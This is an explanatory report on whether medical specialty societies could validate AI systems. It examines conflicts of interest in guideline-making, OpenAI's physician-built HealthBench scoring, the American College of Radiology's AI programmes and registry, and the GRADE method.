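# Can professional bodies be trusted to validate AI? Lessons from clinical guidelines

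## What would it mean for a professional body to validate an AI system?

A professional body is a membership organisation that sets standards for a profession and educates and represents its members. Most branches of medicine have at least one, known as a specialty society, such as those for cardiologists, radiologists and kidney doctors. For decades these societies have published clinical guidelines, which set out recommended care for a disease or procedure. Now that AI systems answer medical questions and read scans, physicians' organisations have proposed that the societies also validate these systems. Validating an AI system means judging, on evidence, that it behaves acceptably for a stated use. The validator is whoever makes that judgement and is accountable for it.

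### Societies, guidelines and panels

The Council of Medical Specialty Societies (CMSS), an umbrella organisation for American specialty societies, defines a specialty society in its *Code for Interactions with Companies* (CMSS, 2026) as a non-profit whose aims can include advancing its members' professional interests and improving patient care. These two aims are usually compatible, but much of the difficulty with using societies as validators arises when they conflict.

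*Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust*, a 2011 Institute of Medicine report, defines clinical guidelines as recommendations that draw on a systematic review and weigh the benefits and harms of the alternatives. A systematic review finds and appraises research by methods fixed in advance. A sponsor, often a professional society, picks the topic and appoints a guideline panel. The panel frames the questions, reviews the evidence or hires someone to do so, and agrees on recommendations. Specialty societies do more of this work than anyone else. *Conflicts of Interest and Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a 2009 National Academies chapter, credits them with 959 of the 2,343 guidelines then in the main American database.

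The same chapter cites the methods manual of two American heart organisations, which acknowledges that the evidence seldom leads directly to an indisputable recommendation. Panels therefore have to use their judgement, so it matters who sits on them and what those members stand to gain.

### Conflicts of interest

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, also from 2009, divides a conflict of interest into three parts. The primary interest is what a professional owes to others, such as a patient's welfare or honest research. The secondary interest is something else the professional may want, such as money, promotion or a favour for a colleague. The conflict is the situation in which the secondary interest could unduly influence judgement about the primary one. Because the conflict is a risk, it exists even if the secondary interest never affects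 anyone's judgement. A doctor may be right that consulting fees have never changed their decisions and still have a conflict.

Most rules deal with financial conflicts, largely because they are easier to count than intellectual ones. The financial ties that CMSS covers include wages, fees and shares held within the past 24 months, and company research funding that goes to the investigator's institution. Such ties are common on guideline panels. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* offers the plainest example of an intellectual conflict, a panellist who must weigh his or her own study, and who probably believes its results and would like others to believe them.

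An organisational conflict of interest belongs to the society itself. If a society receives income from the maker of a product under review, the conflict remains even if every conflicted panellist leaves the room. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* sets out a framework in which an institution can also benefit when a recommendation increases demand for its services.

The National Academies' committee gave good reasons why people cannot simply check whether a professional decision was right. Most people who depend on such a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may only be able to do so after the harm is done. Many decisions also have decent reasons on each side, and whether people accept them then depends on whether they trust whoever decided. An AI validator would work under the same conditions, since people would use it because they cannot do the checking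 themselves.

### Why companies look outside

By that definition, a developer that grades its own medical product has a conflict of interest, even if its staff are honest. A 2025 report by the Council on Science and Public Health of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, gives a cautionary example. In the mid-2010s, the health-records company Epic released a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and kept its workings proprietary. Outside researchers later found that the tool missed 67% of sepsis cases. It also raised alerts on 18% of all hospital patients, when about 7% had sepsis.

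Regulators do some of the checking. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices by January 2025. However, a review of 692 of them, cited by the Council, found that only 46% of the companies had given the agency results from performance studies. The gap is larger for general-purpose chatbots. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, from November 2024, placed tools like ChatGPT well outside the legal definition of a medical device.

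Doctors have adopted AI quickly. In Fierce Healthcare's *AMA launches initiative in bid for AI policy leadership*, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, described the question clinicians ask: "How do they know they can trust this tool?" A developer's own assurances cannot settle that, but a respected society's approval might. This makes the approval commercially valuable and gives companies a reason to seek it under lenient standards.

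### Five roles

"Validation" covers several jobs, and a society could accept one and decline the rest.

A professional body could supply the reference answers against which someone else scores the system. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard professor of biomedical informatics, supplied such answers alone in an experiment described in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). He drew 200 pairs from 1,000 simulated patients, decided which patient in each pair should come first, and compared his choices with those of GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. The models did well on straightforward pairs but agreed with him less on ambiguous ones, especially where both patients had acute needs. The models may have been wrong, or a second doctor might also have disagreed with Kohane, and one doctor's answers cannot show which. Anyone who uses a professional body's reference answers has to trust that they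 represent competent opinion across the field and that the body has recorded disagreement where it exists.

A body that writes the tests has a different kind of power, because it chooses the cases and decides which mistakes count. The National Academies' committee warned that guideline groups in need of industry money may propose topics that attract it, for instance how to use a product but never whether to use it. A test of a medical chatbot could have the same gap, with fifty questions on explaining a prescription and none on when to send the user to hospital. Outsiders need to trust that the test covers the important cases and that the developer has not seen the questions.

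A society could instead have its members grade the system's responses. This is the closest of the five to what clinicians do every day. The graders need to know the subject, have no stake in the result, and agree with each other enough that a different set of graders would give much the same marks.

Certification requires more trust, because the society puts its name on a whole product for a stated use, and hospitals and patients then rely on that name without reading the evidence. Whether they can trust the society depends on how it earns its money and whether it would refuse a paying applicant or later withdraw a certificate. The existing rules may not cover this. CMSS defines a "company" as a business that mainly makes or sells health products or services, and says it does not intend to include firms outside the healthcare sector. That seems to exclude general-purpose AI developers. If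 so, a society could follow the CMSS code fully and still have no rule for dealing with such a client, unless it had adopted stricter policies of its own, as CMSS allows.

Finally, a society could monitor the system in use. The AMA noted in 2024 that language models can give different answers to the same facts from one day to the next, so a certificate can quickly become outdated. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that AMA delegates want the AI tools that health insurers use to review claims audited at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially. Radiology's professional bodies already run their own AI programmes. Monitoring needs steady funding and access to data, and if the developer provides both, the public has to trust the society to report problems with a product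 whose developer it depends on.

### The growth hormone case

All five roles assume that someone can say what a good answer is. In medicine, that often depends partly on facts and partly on what people want. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a pair of cases.

The first patient is a boy of eight, shorter than 97% of boys his age. His growth hormone peaks below 2 on a stimulation test where the normal level is above 10, and a mutation disables the gene for it. Treating him with synthetic hormone is uncontroversial. The second is fourteen and has always been at the 10th percentile for height. He has no relevant mutation, his bones are not maturing late, and his hormone peaks at 8. The proposed treatment would give him more hormone than a body naturally makes.

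Some of the argument over the older boy is about facts. American doctors count a peak above 10 as normal, while many other countries use 7, so a reading of 8 is low in America but normal in those countries. Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the argument comes from the trade-off between risk and benefit. An endocrinologist might weigh two years of daily injections, with their rare side effects, against a gain that may be tiny or nil. The boy may feel that even a chance of two centimetres is worth it. His parents, the insurer and the drug company may each want something else.

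Decision analysis, a method that medicine adopted in the 1950s, keeps the two parts of the dispute separate. It assigns each outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how much a person values that outcome. In a simplified version, let *p* be the chance of gaining two centimetres, *u* the value someone places on the gain, and *c* how burdensome they find the treatment. Treatment is worthwhile to them when *p* × *u* is greater than *c*. Suppose, using invented figures, that everybody accepts that *p* is 0.3 and *c* is 2. If the boy values the gain at 10 and the doctor values it at 4, the boy gets 3 and wants the injections, while the doctor gets 1.2 and advises against them, though neither has made a medical error.

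A society of endocrinologists has authority over *p* but no special authority over *u*, because a vote by its panel combines only the preferences of endocrinologists. Researchers can measure utilities. In the standard gamble, for example, a person chooses between living with an illness for certain and a gamble between full health and death, and the researcher adjusts the odds until the person has no preference. But Yu and colleagues point out that the utilities of competing parties can be fundamentally incompatible, and that a group's combined preference may not match any individual's.

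AI makes the problem more visible, because a user can change the values behind an answer with one sentence. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the older boy's case three times, asking it to respond once each as the physician, the insurer and the parents. In a 2025 talk reported by Harvard Magazine, Kohane described a similar case in which the model recommended treatment when prompted as an endocrinologist and produced a scientific rationale for refusal when prompted as an insurance representative. Even when the user assigns no role, the answer reflects somebody's values. OpenAI tuned InstructGPT, an earlier model, with the help of only about 40 contractors recruited through crowdsourcing websites.

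Keeping out everyone with a financial stake would remove the drug company and the insurer, but the boy and his doctor could still disagree in good faith. A validator would have to decide whether to pass a system that recommends treatment, one that advises against it, or only one that asks the boy what he wants.

Professional bodies have settled questions like this before, with a mixed record. Doctors estimate kidney function with an equation, and for years, until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the estimate according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment brought the estimate closer to measured kidney function. In 2020 major hospitals began to object, partly because the adjustment could delay a Black patient's eligibility for a transplant. A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology then recommended a new equation without race, to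 balance accuracy and equity.

### Who decides whether an AI system is explainable?

In June 2025 the AMA's House of Delegates, its policy-making assembly, gave specialty societies a part in one narrow kind of validation, that of explainability, which is roughly whether a person can see how a system reached its output. The Council's report gives the well-known example of an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves, until researchers found that it had learned to recognise the snow in the wolf photographs. An expert who could see the basis for its answers would have rejected them.

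*Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that, under the policy, a system counts as explainable only if a qualified human can interpret its explanation and act on it. Only independent third parties, "such as regulatory agencies or appropriate specialty societies", should judge such claims, not the developer. This restriction is sound because an explanation can be persuasive and wrong, and the FDA has warned in draft guidance that badly designed explanations could significantly mislead users.

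The policy binds nobody outside the AMA, and a society's ruling that a system is explainable does not mean the society has found it safe. Delegates added that explainability is no substitute for evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials. The Council compared AI with acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors trust although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain.

The wording also assumes that a specialty society is an independent third party. A society may well be independent of the developer, but it is not independent of the profession, and the Council itself described explainable AI as at its core "a question of physician autonomy". In 2026 delegates went further and told the AMA to seek laws requiring autonomous AI tools in healthcare to work at the direction of the treating physician. Such laws may be wise, and patients may well prefer them, but they would also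 protect doctors' work. A profession that has taken this position is poorly placed to judge on its own whether a system can safely work without a doctor.

### The case for professional bodies, and the doubt

The case for using professional bodies is still strong. Specialists see the patients and know which errors do damage, and AMA policy calls specialty societies, along with clinical experts and informaticists, "best positioned" to set standards for AI in their fields. Societies also have a legitimacy that a consultancy hired by a developer would lack, because doctors already accept their guidance and the public holds doctors in fairly high regard. They can also reach working clinicians: the AMA convenes more than 190 state and specialty societies, and guidelines already influence what insurers cover and how hospitals assess doctors. It is hard to name another kind of organisation with all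 these advantages.

A profession's judgement may not hold when money or its own standing is at stake. In 1995 the US Congress nearly cut off funding for a federal health research agency after back surgeons, who disagreed with its guideline on low back pain, lobbied against it. The agency survived but stopped writing guidelines. One later review, which the National Academies' committee cited, concluded that the quality of guidelines suffered as a result. None of this required money from companies. AI validation would also involve companies with a great deal to spend, and systems that could take over part of the work of the people judging them.

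## How do AI companies and professional bodies check AI systems now?

Doctors already do three of the five jobs for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT: they supply reference answers, write tests and grade responses. They do this as individuals chosen by the company. The American College of Radiology, a specialty society, instead recognises hospitals that manage AI well and collects data on how the software performs in use. Other organisations have published advice and left the checking to doctors and hospitals.

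### OpenAI's physicians

OpenAI's network has more than 260 physicians across 60 countries and 26 specialties. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI (2026) had reported 600,000 in January. If the physicians shared the additional reviews evenly, each did about 17 a week, so this is probably a sideline for most of them.

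In *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, described three layers of physicians who work with the company. Some give informal advice on strategy. A working group compares answers, looks for blind spots and tries to make new products fail, and it is in constant contact with OpenAI's staff on Slack. ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI's product for hospitals, went through nine rounds of this testing over six months. A few close advisers then turn the whole network's views into tests and training data.

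Singhal argues that a principle such as "do no harm" does not determine what a model should do in most situations, and that two or three people cannot write down the right behaviour for all of them. OpenAI therefore asks hundreds of doctors about particular cases and builds up from their answers. The argument is reasonable, and few guideline panels could draw on doctors from so many countries.

The network is still not a professional body. *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* (Becker's, January 2026) lists 13 doctors who had worked on the company's main health benchmark, along with the hospitals that employ them, such as Stanford and Mount Sinai. The doctors are well qualified, but they have no mandate from other doctors. They do not elect anyone or vote on a common position, and they have no collective endorsement to withdraw if OpenAI ignores them. OpenAI is the validator,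 because it picks the doctors, sets their tasks and decides which results to publish.

Doctors who do this work may also have little job security. Mercor, an agency that supplies experts to AI laboratories, pays weekly, and projects can end early "depending on needs and performance", according to *Healthcare Expert*, its job advertisement for physicians. OpenAI's terms may be better, but a doctor on a contract like Mercor's has some reason to avoid being seen as difficult. A guideline panellist who received similar fees from a drug company would normally have to declare them.

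### From a rubric to a score

OpenAI released HealthBench, its main health benchmark, in May 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* describes it as a set of 5,000 conversations with 48,562 scoring criteria, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians. An AI model generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to make a model fail.

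Each conversation stops at a message from the user, and the model under test has to reply. A physician has already written a rubric for that conversation, which is a list of things a good or bad reply might contain, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A second model, GPT-4.1, then reads the reply and marks each criterion as met or not met. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) sets out how the marks become a score:

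score = points for all the criteria met ÷ total of the positive points available

*HealthBench*, UK Government BEIS's guide to running the benchmark, gives a worked example of a patient who has questions about starting insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why the patient needs it. Suppose the rubric also gives 7 points for describing the signs of low blood sugar and deducts 8 for telling the patient to adjust the dose alone (the 7 and 8 are invented figures). A reply that only explains the need for insulin scores 5 out of 12, or 42%. A reply that includes both explanations but also gives the dangerous advice scores 4 out of 12, or 33%.

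The two scores are close, although the second reply could put someone in hospital. Averaging over 5,000 conversations hides the difference further, because many thorough replies can offset a few dangerous ones. OpenAI publishes one measure of bad outcomes, which is the worst score a model gets when it is run many times on the same conversation. Singhal said that the worst attempts of o3, a 2025 model, beat the best attempts of the older GPT-4o. This measures how consistent a model is, but it doesn't identify the errors that would do the most harm.

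HealthBench also has two smaller versions. One keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed were relevant to the conversation. The other, HealthBench Hard, contains the conversations where existing models from several companies did worst. GPT-4o scored zero on it. By early 2026, OpenAI's best model had reached about 40%, while competitors' models scored in the 20s.

Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced *HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's version of HealthBench for doctors' own questions. They started from 15,079 candidate examples, in which physicians wrote conversations with ChatGPT for Clinicians about patient care, paperwork or medical research. About a third of the final examples are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds. The researchers also asked specialists to answer every question, with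 web access and no time limit. The specialists scored 43.7 and OpenAI's best system scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

OpenAI made this test and used it on its own product, but the test does not simply favour OpenAI. Hicks and colleagues chose the examples partly because they were hard for OpenAI's recent models, which should have made the company look worse beside its rivals. The comparison with doctors is more doubtful. OpenAI's advisers turn the network's views into both tests and training data, so its models have had a lot of training in giving the kind of answer these physicians reward, which the specialists in the comparison lacked. That training may explain some of the 15-point gap.

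In June 2026 OpenAI reported a second comparison, which did not use that kind of rubric. It said a separate panel of physicians had rated replies from its free model, GPT-5.5 Instant, higher than doctors' replies on accuracy, completeness and the other qualities assessed. This makes the result harder to dismiss as a product of the scoring, although OpenAI ran this comparison too.

Google used physicians as graders before HealthBench existed. Singhal worked there on Med-PaLM, a medical language model, and helped move its testing from multiple-choice exams to general health questions. In one of the resulting papers, physicians preferred the model's answers to clinicians' answers on most of the qualities they rated. Becker's reported in *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also have scores on HealthBench Professional,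 so OpenAI's physicians have in effect written a test for competitors' models.

### How often the doctors agree

For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies from conversations about mental health. They agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Disagreement among the graders is unlikely to explain an improvement that large, but a verdict on a single reply is much less certain.

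OpenAI released the individual marks that physicians gave in HealthBench. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, covering 29,511 cases. Each case is one reply judged on one criterion, nearly always by two doctors. The doctors agreed on 77.5% of cases, which is a fairly modest improvement on chance. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who ticked "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time (0.77² + 0.23²).

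GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is a decent result for an automatic grader, but it also means that any uncertainty in the physicians' marks carries over to the grader's.

Borgohain and Mariathas then looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in how strictly doctors graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks, and removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Doctors grading within their own specialty did not agree noticeably more often either, but this is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had graded. If the finding held up, it would weaken one argument for specialty societies, that specialists judge more consistently. Specialists might still be right more often than other doctors,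 even if they agree no more often.

Missing information had a clearer effect on how often doctors disagreed. They split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded. When the medical evidence was uncertain, they split on 13.4%, almost the same as when nothing was uncertain. Doctors seem to agree more easily on how a model should handle an open medical question than on how it should answer someone who hasn't given their age or said what medicine they take.

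A test-writer could reduce the disagreement by filling in such details, but the test would be less realistic. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps to lead OpenAI's network, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* that the company has to test situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified", because real questions are like that. Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, though, and most of the rest has no known cause. Some of it may come from doctors grading inconsistently, but no doctor graded the same case twice, so nobody can tell how often they would have contradicted themselves.

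A professional body that took over the grading would face the same problem. It could publish how the doctors were divided alongside the score, so that a hospital could see whether a model lost marks for an obvious mistake or for an answer that only a minority of doctors supported.

Companies' public statements rarely include that kind of detail. An OpenAI executive told reporters that the company's latest GPT-5 models correctly send people to emergency care more than 99% of the time, and avoid sending them unnecessarily 99% of the time. Both figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and outside researchers who tested ChatGPT Health reported much worse results. In the same week, a Florida man who blames the chatbot for delayed treatment of a blood clot in his lung asked a court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators had found it safe. Hundreds of physicians had already tested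 OpenAI's models, but he asked for evaluators who do not work for the company.

### The American College of Radiology

Radiology started checking AI earlier than the rest of medicine because software that looks for one finding on one type of scan is easier to check than a chatbot. The American College of Radiology (ACR) first had radiologists write structured descriptions of what an AI tool for a given task should do. It then built AI Central, a searchable list of imaging products that the FDA has cleared.

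AI Central now includes a calculator that predicts how a product will perform in a particular hospital. The share of a product's alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is there. For example, a tool might detect 90% of brain bleeds and correctly clear 90% of scans without one. About 69% of its alerts would be right in a trauma centre where 20% of scans show a bleed, but only about 16% would be right in a clinic where 2% do. A hospital could therefore rely on accurate test results and still end up with a tool that gives so many false alerts that its radiologists learn to ignore it.

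In 2026 the College's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, a formal statement of good practice written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine. Under the parameter, a hospital should form a group to oversee AI, with clinical, technical and compliance leaders, and keep an inventory of every tool and version in use. It should test each tool on site before switching it on, then watch for safety problems and for drift, a gradual change in performance as scanners or patients change. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop using a tool, and it has to protect patients' data.

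Sites that work this way can apply for recognition through ARCH-AI, a programme the College started in 2024. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that 22 health systems with 965 facilities were in the programme. The first sites outside the United States gained recognition in 2026. Of the five roles, ARCH-AI comes closest to certification, but the certificate belongs to the hospital and shows that someone there is checking the software. A patient could easily conclude, wrongly, that the College has checked the software.

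The College also helped to found the Healthcare AI Challenge, in which radiologists grade full radiology reports drafted by AI models. The organisers keep the scans under embargo to prevent developers from seeing them beforehand. The challenge is the closest equivalent in radiology to what OpenAI's physicians do, but the developers do not run it.

The College monitors AI through Assess-AI, a registry it introduced in late 2024. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* points out that American radiology practices have no legal duty to monitor their AI continuously. Ten participants interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* said they were not monitoring theirs, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage. Those who were monitoring their AI often compared its results with radiologists' reports by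 hand, a comparison that Assess-AI automates.

When a hospital uses an AI tool to check a head scan for a bleed, for example, a radiologist also reads the scan and dictates a report. The hospital removes the patient's identity and sends the AI's result, the report and details of the scan to the American College of Radiology (ACR) registry. Because reports are free text and vary between hospitals, ACR uses commercial language models to work out whether the radiologist saw a bleed. ACR calls the result a "surrogate ground truth". The registry then calculates how often the AI and the reports agree, and each hospital can follow its own figure over time and compare it with the national one. When the AI and a report disagree, staff can look up the case locally and find out why.

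The registry covers twelve uses so far, including detecting brain bleeds and misplaced tubes. When Radiology Business counted, only four health systems were fully connected, and dozens more were preparing to join.

### What the comparison can miss

Assess-AI treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer, but the radiologist may have seen the AI's answer before writing it, as is common practice. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), which tested a similar system for brain bleeds, the radiologists could see the AI's results as they dictated their reports.

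If radiologists come to trust the AI and look less carefully at scans it has cleared, its recorded detection rate can rise even as more bleeds are missed. Suppose that 100 patients have a bleed and the AI finds 90, which radiologists confirm. If they check the other scans as carefully as they would without AI, they catch 8 of the 10 bleeds it missed. The registry then counts 98 bleeds and puts the AI's detection rate at 92% (90 out of 98). If they check less carefully and catch only 4 of the 10, the registry counts 94 bleeds and puts the rate at 96%, although four more patients have gone home with an undetected bleed.

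*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* offers tentative evidence of this from Britain. It tracked agreement between AI and human readers of chest X-rays at two NHS trusts over three months. Agreement held steady at one trust and rose at the other, while the AI's output stayed stable for most findings. The researchers suspected that automation was influencing the readers. Two trusts are too few to settle the matter, and the study simulated live use by running its software on past X-rays, but it shows that agreement can rise without the software improving.

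The registry also misses mistakes that the AI and the radiologist share, because it counts them as agreement and staff have no reason to open the case. To find them, somebody would have to follow up patients whose scans were cleared by both the AI and the radiologist, or have a radiologist read a random sample of scans before seeing the AI's answer. Either would cost more than the present method, and low cost is much of Assess-AI's appeal.

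Labeling errors by the language models that read the reports can make the AI tool look worse than it is. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) used simulations to examine how these errors distort a tool's measured performance. The effect can be large when a condition is rare. If 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed and the language model wrongly labels 1% of the clear reports as bleeds, it adds about 10 false bleeds to the 20 real ones. An AI tool that made no mistakes would then appear to have missed a third of the bleeds.

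Radiologists' deference makes the AI look more accurate than it is, and mislabelled reports make it look less accurate. The two errors could cancel out in a given hospital, but no one could tell from the registry's figure alone. Assess-AI is more reliable for detecting a sudden drop in performance. If a new scanner causes a tool to start missing bleeds, agreement should fall sharply, and the hospital can investigate regardless of the exact rate beforehand.

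The College is now working on ways to assess models that draft the radiologist's report. If it again judges the AI against the final report, the problem becomes much worse, because the AI will have written most of that report. If a radiologist signed a draft without reading it, the draft and the final report would match perfectly.

Even with these faults, the College comes closer than anyone else described here to being a professional body that validates AI. It writes the standard, grades some models, recognises sites and monitors tools in use. It also has an interest in hospitals adopting its practice parameter, since each one that does is a likely customer for its other programmes. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* lists initiatives or proposals from radiology societies elsewhere, including those of Europe and of Australia and New Zealand, alongside the American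 ones. Some American societies license their guidelines to AI companies, which a society can do without judging the product that uses its content.

### Guides for doctors and hospitals

The AMA's AI Specialty Collaborative, which brings together 21 specialty societies and associations, took on a more modest task. Its first advice to working doctors, the *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), is a list of questions to ask in five domains: what the tool is for and who should use it, whether its data resemble the doctor's own patients, what could go wrong, how well it performs, and how it fits into daily work and who will monitor it.

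The best material comes from the medical specialties and includes several points that a general-purpose tester could overlook. Dermatologists should find out whether a skin cancer tool works on the scalp and hands. Emergency doctors may reasonably accept more false alarms from a triage tool, because missing a critical patient is worse. Psychiatrists should know what happens when a user unexpectedly tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Doctors should also be wary of a developer that reports "no notable biases" without giving results for separate groups of patients.

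But the guide is not a test. It has no pass mark, and each doctor decides how much risk is acceptable. The AMA states in a disclaimer that it does not endorse any product. The guide therefore fills none of the five roles, and is better described as help for doctors who have to validate AI tools themselves. Most of their answers will come from the developer, usually through a model card, a standard summary of what a tool does and how well it did in testing. A doctor with good questions can spot a gap in a model card, but has no practical way to tell whether a number in it is wrong.

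In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. Neither organization is a professional body. They advise hospitals to set up oversight of AI, protect patients' data, check tools for bias, monitor them and report safety problems. They leave validation largely to the hospitals, which should get what information they can from the developer and test the tool in their own setting.

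A large teaching hospital can do that, but a small one may not have enough patients. If it sees 20 brain bleeds a year, a tool that misses 10% of them will miss two in an average year, and one that misses 20% will miss four. But the better tool will also miss four or more in about 13% of years by chance, so the hospital could use the worse one for several years before it had good evidence of a problem. Pooling cases from many hospitals would reveal the difference much sooner, and a professional society that already runs a national registry is well placed to do it.

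## How are clinical guidelines made, and how much does their quality vary?

Specialty societies have little experience of judging AI, but researchers have measured how well these societies write clinical guidelines. The two jobs are similar because in both, a group of experts weighs incomplete evidence and tells other people what they can rely on. The quality of guidelines is uneven, and some of the faults come from the way societies govern themselves, so those faults would probably also affect how they judge AI.

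### From a question to a recommendation

A cardiology society might want to advise on beta-blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, for people about to have major surgery. Its panel first has to turn this topic into a question that research can answer, usually by naming a population, a treatment, an alternative and an outcome. Here the question might be whether people with heart disease who start a beta-blocker shortly before high-risk surgery are less likely to die within 30 days than people who take a placebo. The choice of outcome can determine the recommendation, because a panel that asked only about heart attacks could recommend a drug that prevents them but causes strokes.

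The society also chooses the panel. The European Society of Cardiology (ESC) holds an open call for members each year, and its panels work for two years, according to its *Guidelines Development* page. A panel on surgery would need cardiologists, surgeons and anaesthetists, as well as somebody who can judge research methods and somebody who has been a patient. Many societies apply conflict-of-interest rules to panel members from this point on.

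The next step is a systematic review, in which reviewers search research databases, discard studies that do not fit the question and extract the results from the rest. Where they can, they combine the results in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to the more informative studies. In 2008 a federal official told the National Academies' committee that reviewing a complex topic could cost $300,000 to $350,000 or more. Some societies rely on staff and volunteers instead, and the committee found that the rigour of their reviews varied considerably.

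The panel then grades the evidence, drafts a recommendation and votes. Ontario's cancer agency describes its rules in *Clinical Utility of Multigene Profiling Assays in Early-Stage Invasive Breast Cancer*, a guideline on genetic tests of tumours. At least 75% of the expert panel must vote or give a reason for abstaining, and 75% of those who vote must approve. A panel of 20 could therefore approve a guideline with 12 votes if only 15 members voted. Three specialists in research methods must also all approve the document. Readers can't tell whether 12 of 20 experts supported a recommendation or all 20 did unless the guideline reports the vote.

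Outside reviewers comment on the draft, and the society's own committees usually have the last word. There can be many stages of review. *Introduction to A Compendium of Strategies to Prevent Healthcare-Associated Infections* describes guidance that went from its authors to an expert panel, then to the guideline committees of two societies, the boards of three societies, a hospital association and the Joint Commission. Each of these bodies could catch an error, but could also ask for a change that suited its members.

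### Certainty and strength

Many guideline groups, including the World Health Organization (WHO), assess their work with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). This system has two ratings, which a panel is supposed to keep separate.

The certainty of evidence is how confident the panel is that the measured effect is close to the true one. It can be high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, which record what happened to patients whose doctors chose their treatment, starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies had flawed methods, conflicting results or too few participants, or if their patients differed from those in the question. It also lowers the rating if it suspects that researchers did not publish unfavourable results.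 A very large effect can raise the rating of observational evidence.

A recommendation is either strong or conditional. A strong one means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, and a conditional one means that a good number would refuse it. Strength depends on certainty, side effects, cost and what patients value. In the growth hormone case, certainty is how well anyone knows *p*, the chance of benefit, while strength also depends on *u* and *c*, the value and the burden that people attach to the treatment. A panel could have high certainty that injections add one centimetre and still make only a conditional recommendation.

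A panel can also be right to make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, such as when a cheap and fairly safe treatment might prevent an otherwise likely death. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* examined 456 recommendations from WHO guidelines that used GRADE, and found that 55.5% of the 289 strong ones rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these were presumably emergencies or obvious cases, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. A validator would therefore have to check the certainty of the evidence before marking an AI system down for departing from a strong recommendation, since the system might have read the evidence more accurately than the panel did.

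### The board's approval

By the time a guideline reaches a society's leaders, the experts have already reviewed the evidence and voted. Sonis and Chen (2020), in *Approval processes in evidence-based clinical practice guidelines sponsored by medical specialty societies*, read the websites, procedure manuals and guidelines of all 43 members of the Council of Medical Specialty Societies to find out what the leaders can then do. Thirty-six societies had produced at least one guideline with a systematic review and explicit ratings of the evidence. In 27 of the 36, a body representing the whole society, such as its board of directors, had to approve the content. None of the 27 specified the criteria for that decision.

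A society has good reason to check what goes out under its name, because a panel can misread the evidence or recommend something that no hospital could carry out. But the board also represents the members' professional interests. If a panel of surgeons concluded that a common operation worked no better than exercise, the board that had to approve this advice would answer to people who earn their living from the operation. It could ask for softer wording, or the panel might soften the text unasked, knowing from the start that the board had to approve it. Recusal by individual panellists does not remove this conflict, because it comes from the organisation's structure.

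Sonis and Chen could study only written procedures. They had no evidence that any board had altered a guideline to protect its members, and they expected such evidence to be hard to get. Nineteen of the 27 societies also let members, outside reviewers or special committees comment before the board decided, which may reduce the risk of such changes. But when a board has no published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed a guideline to correct it or to benefit the society's members.

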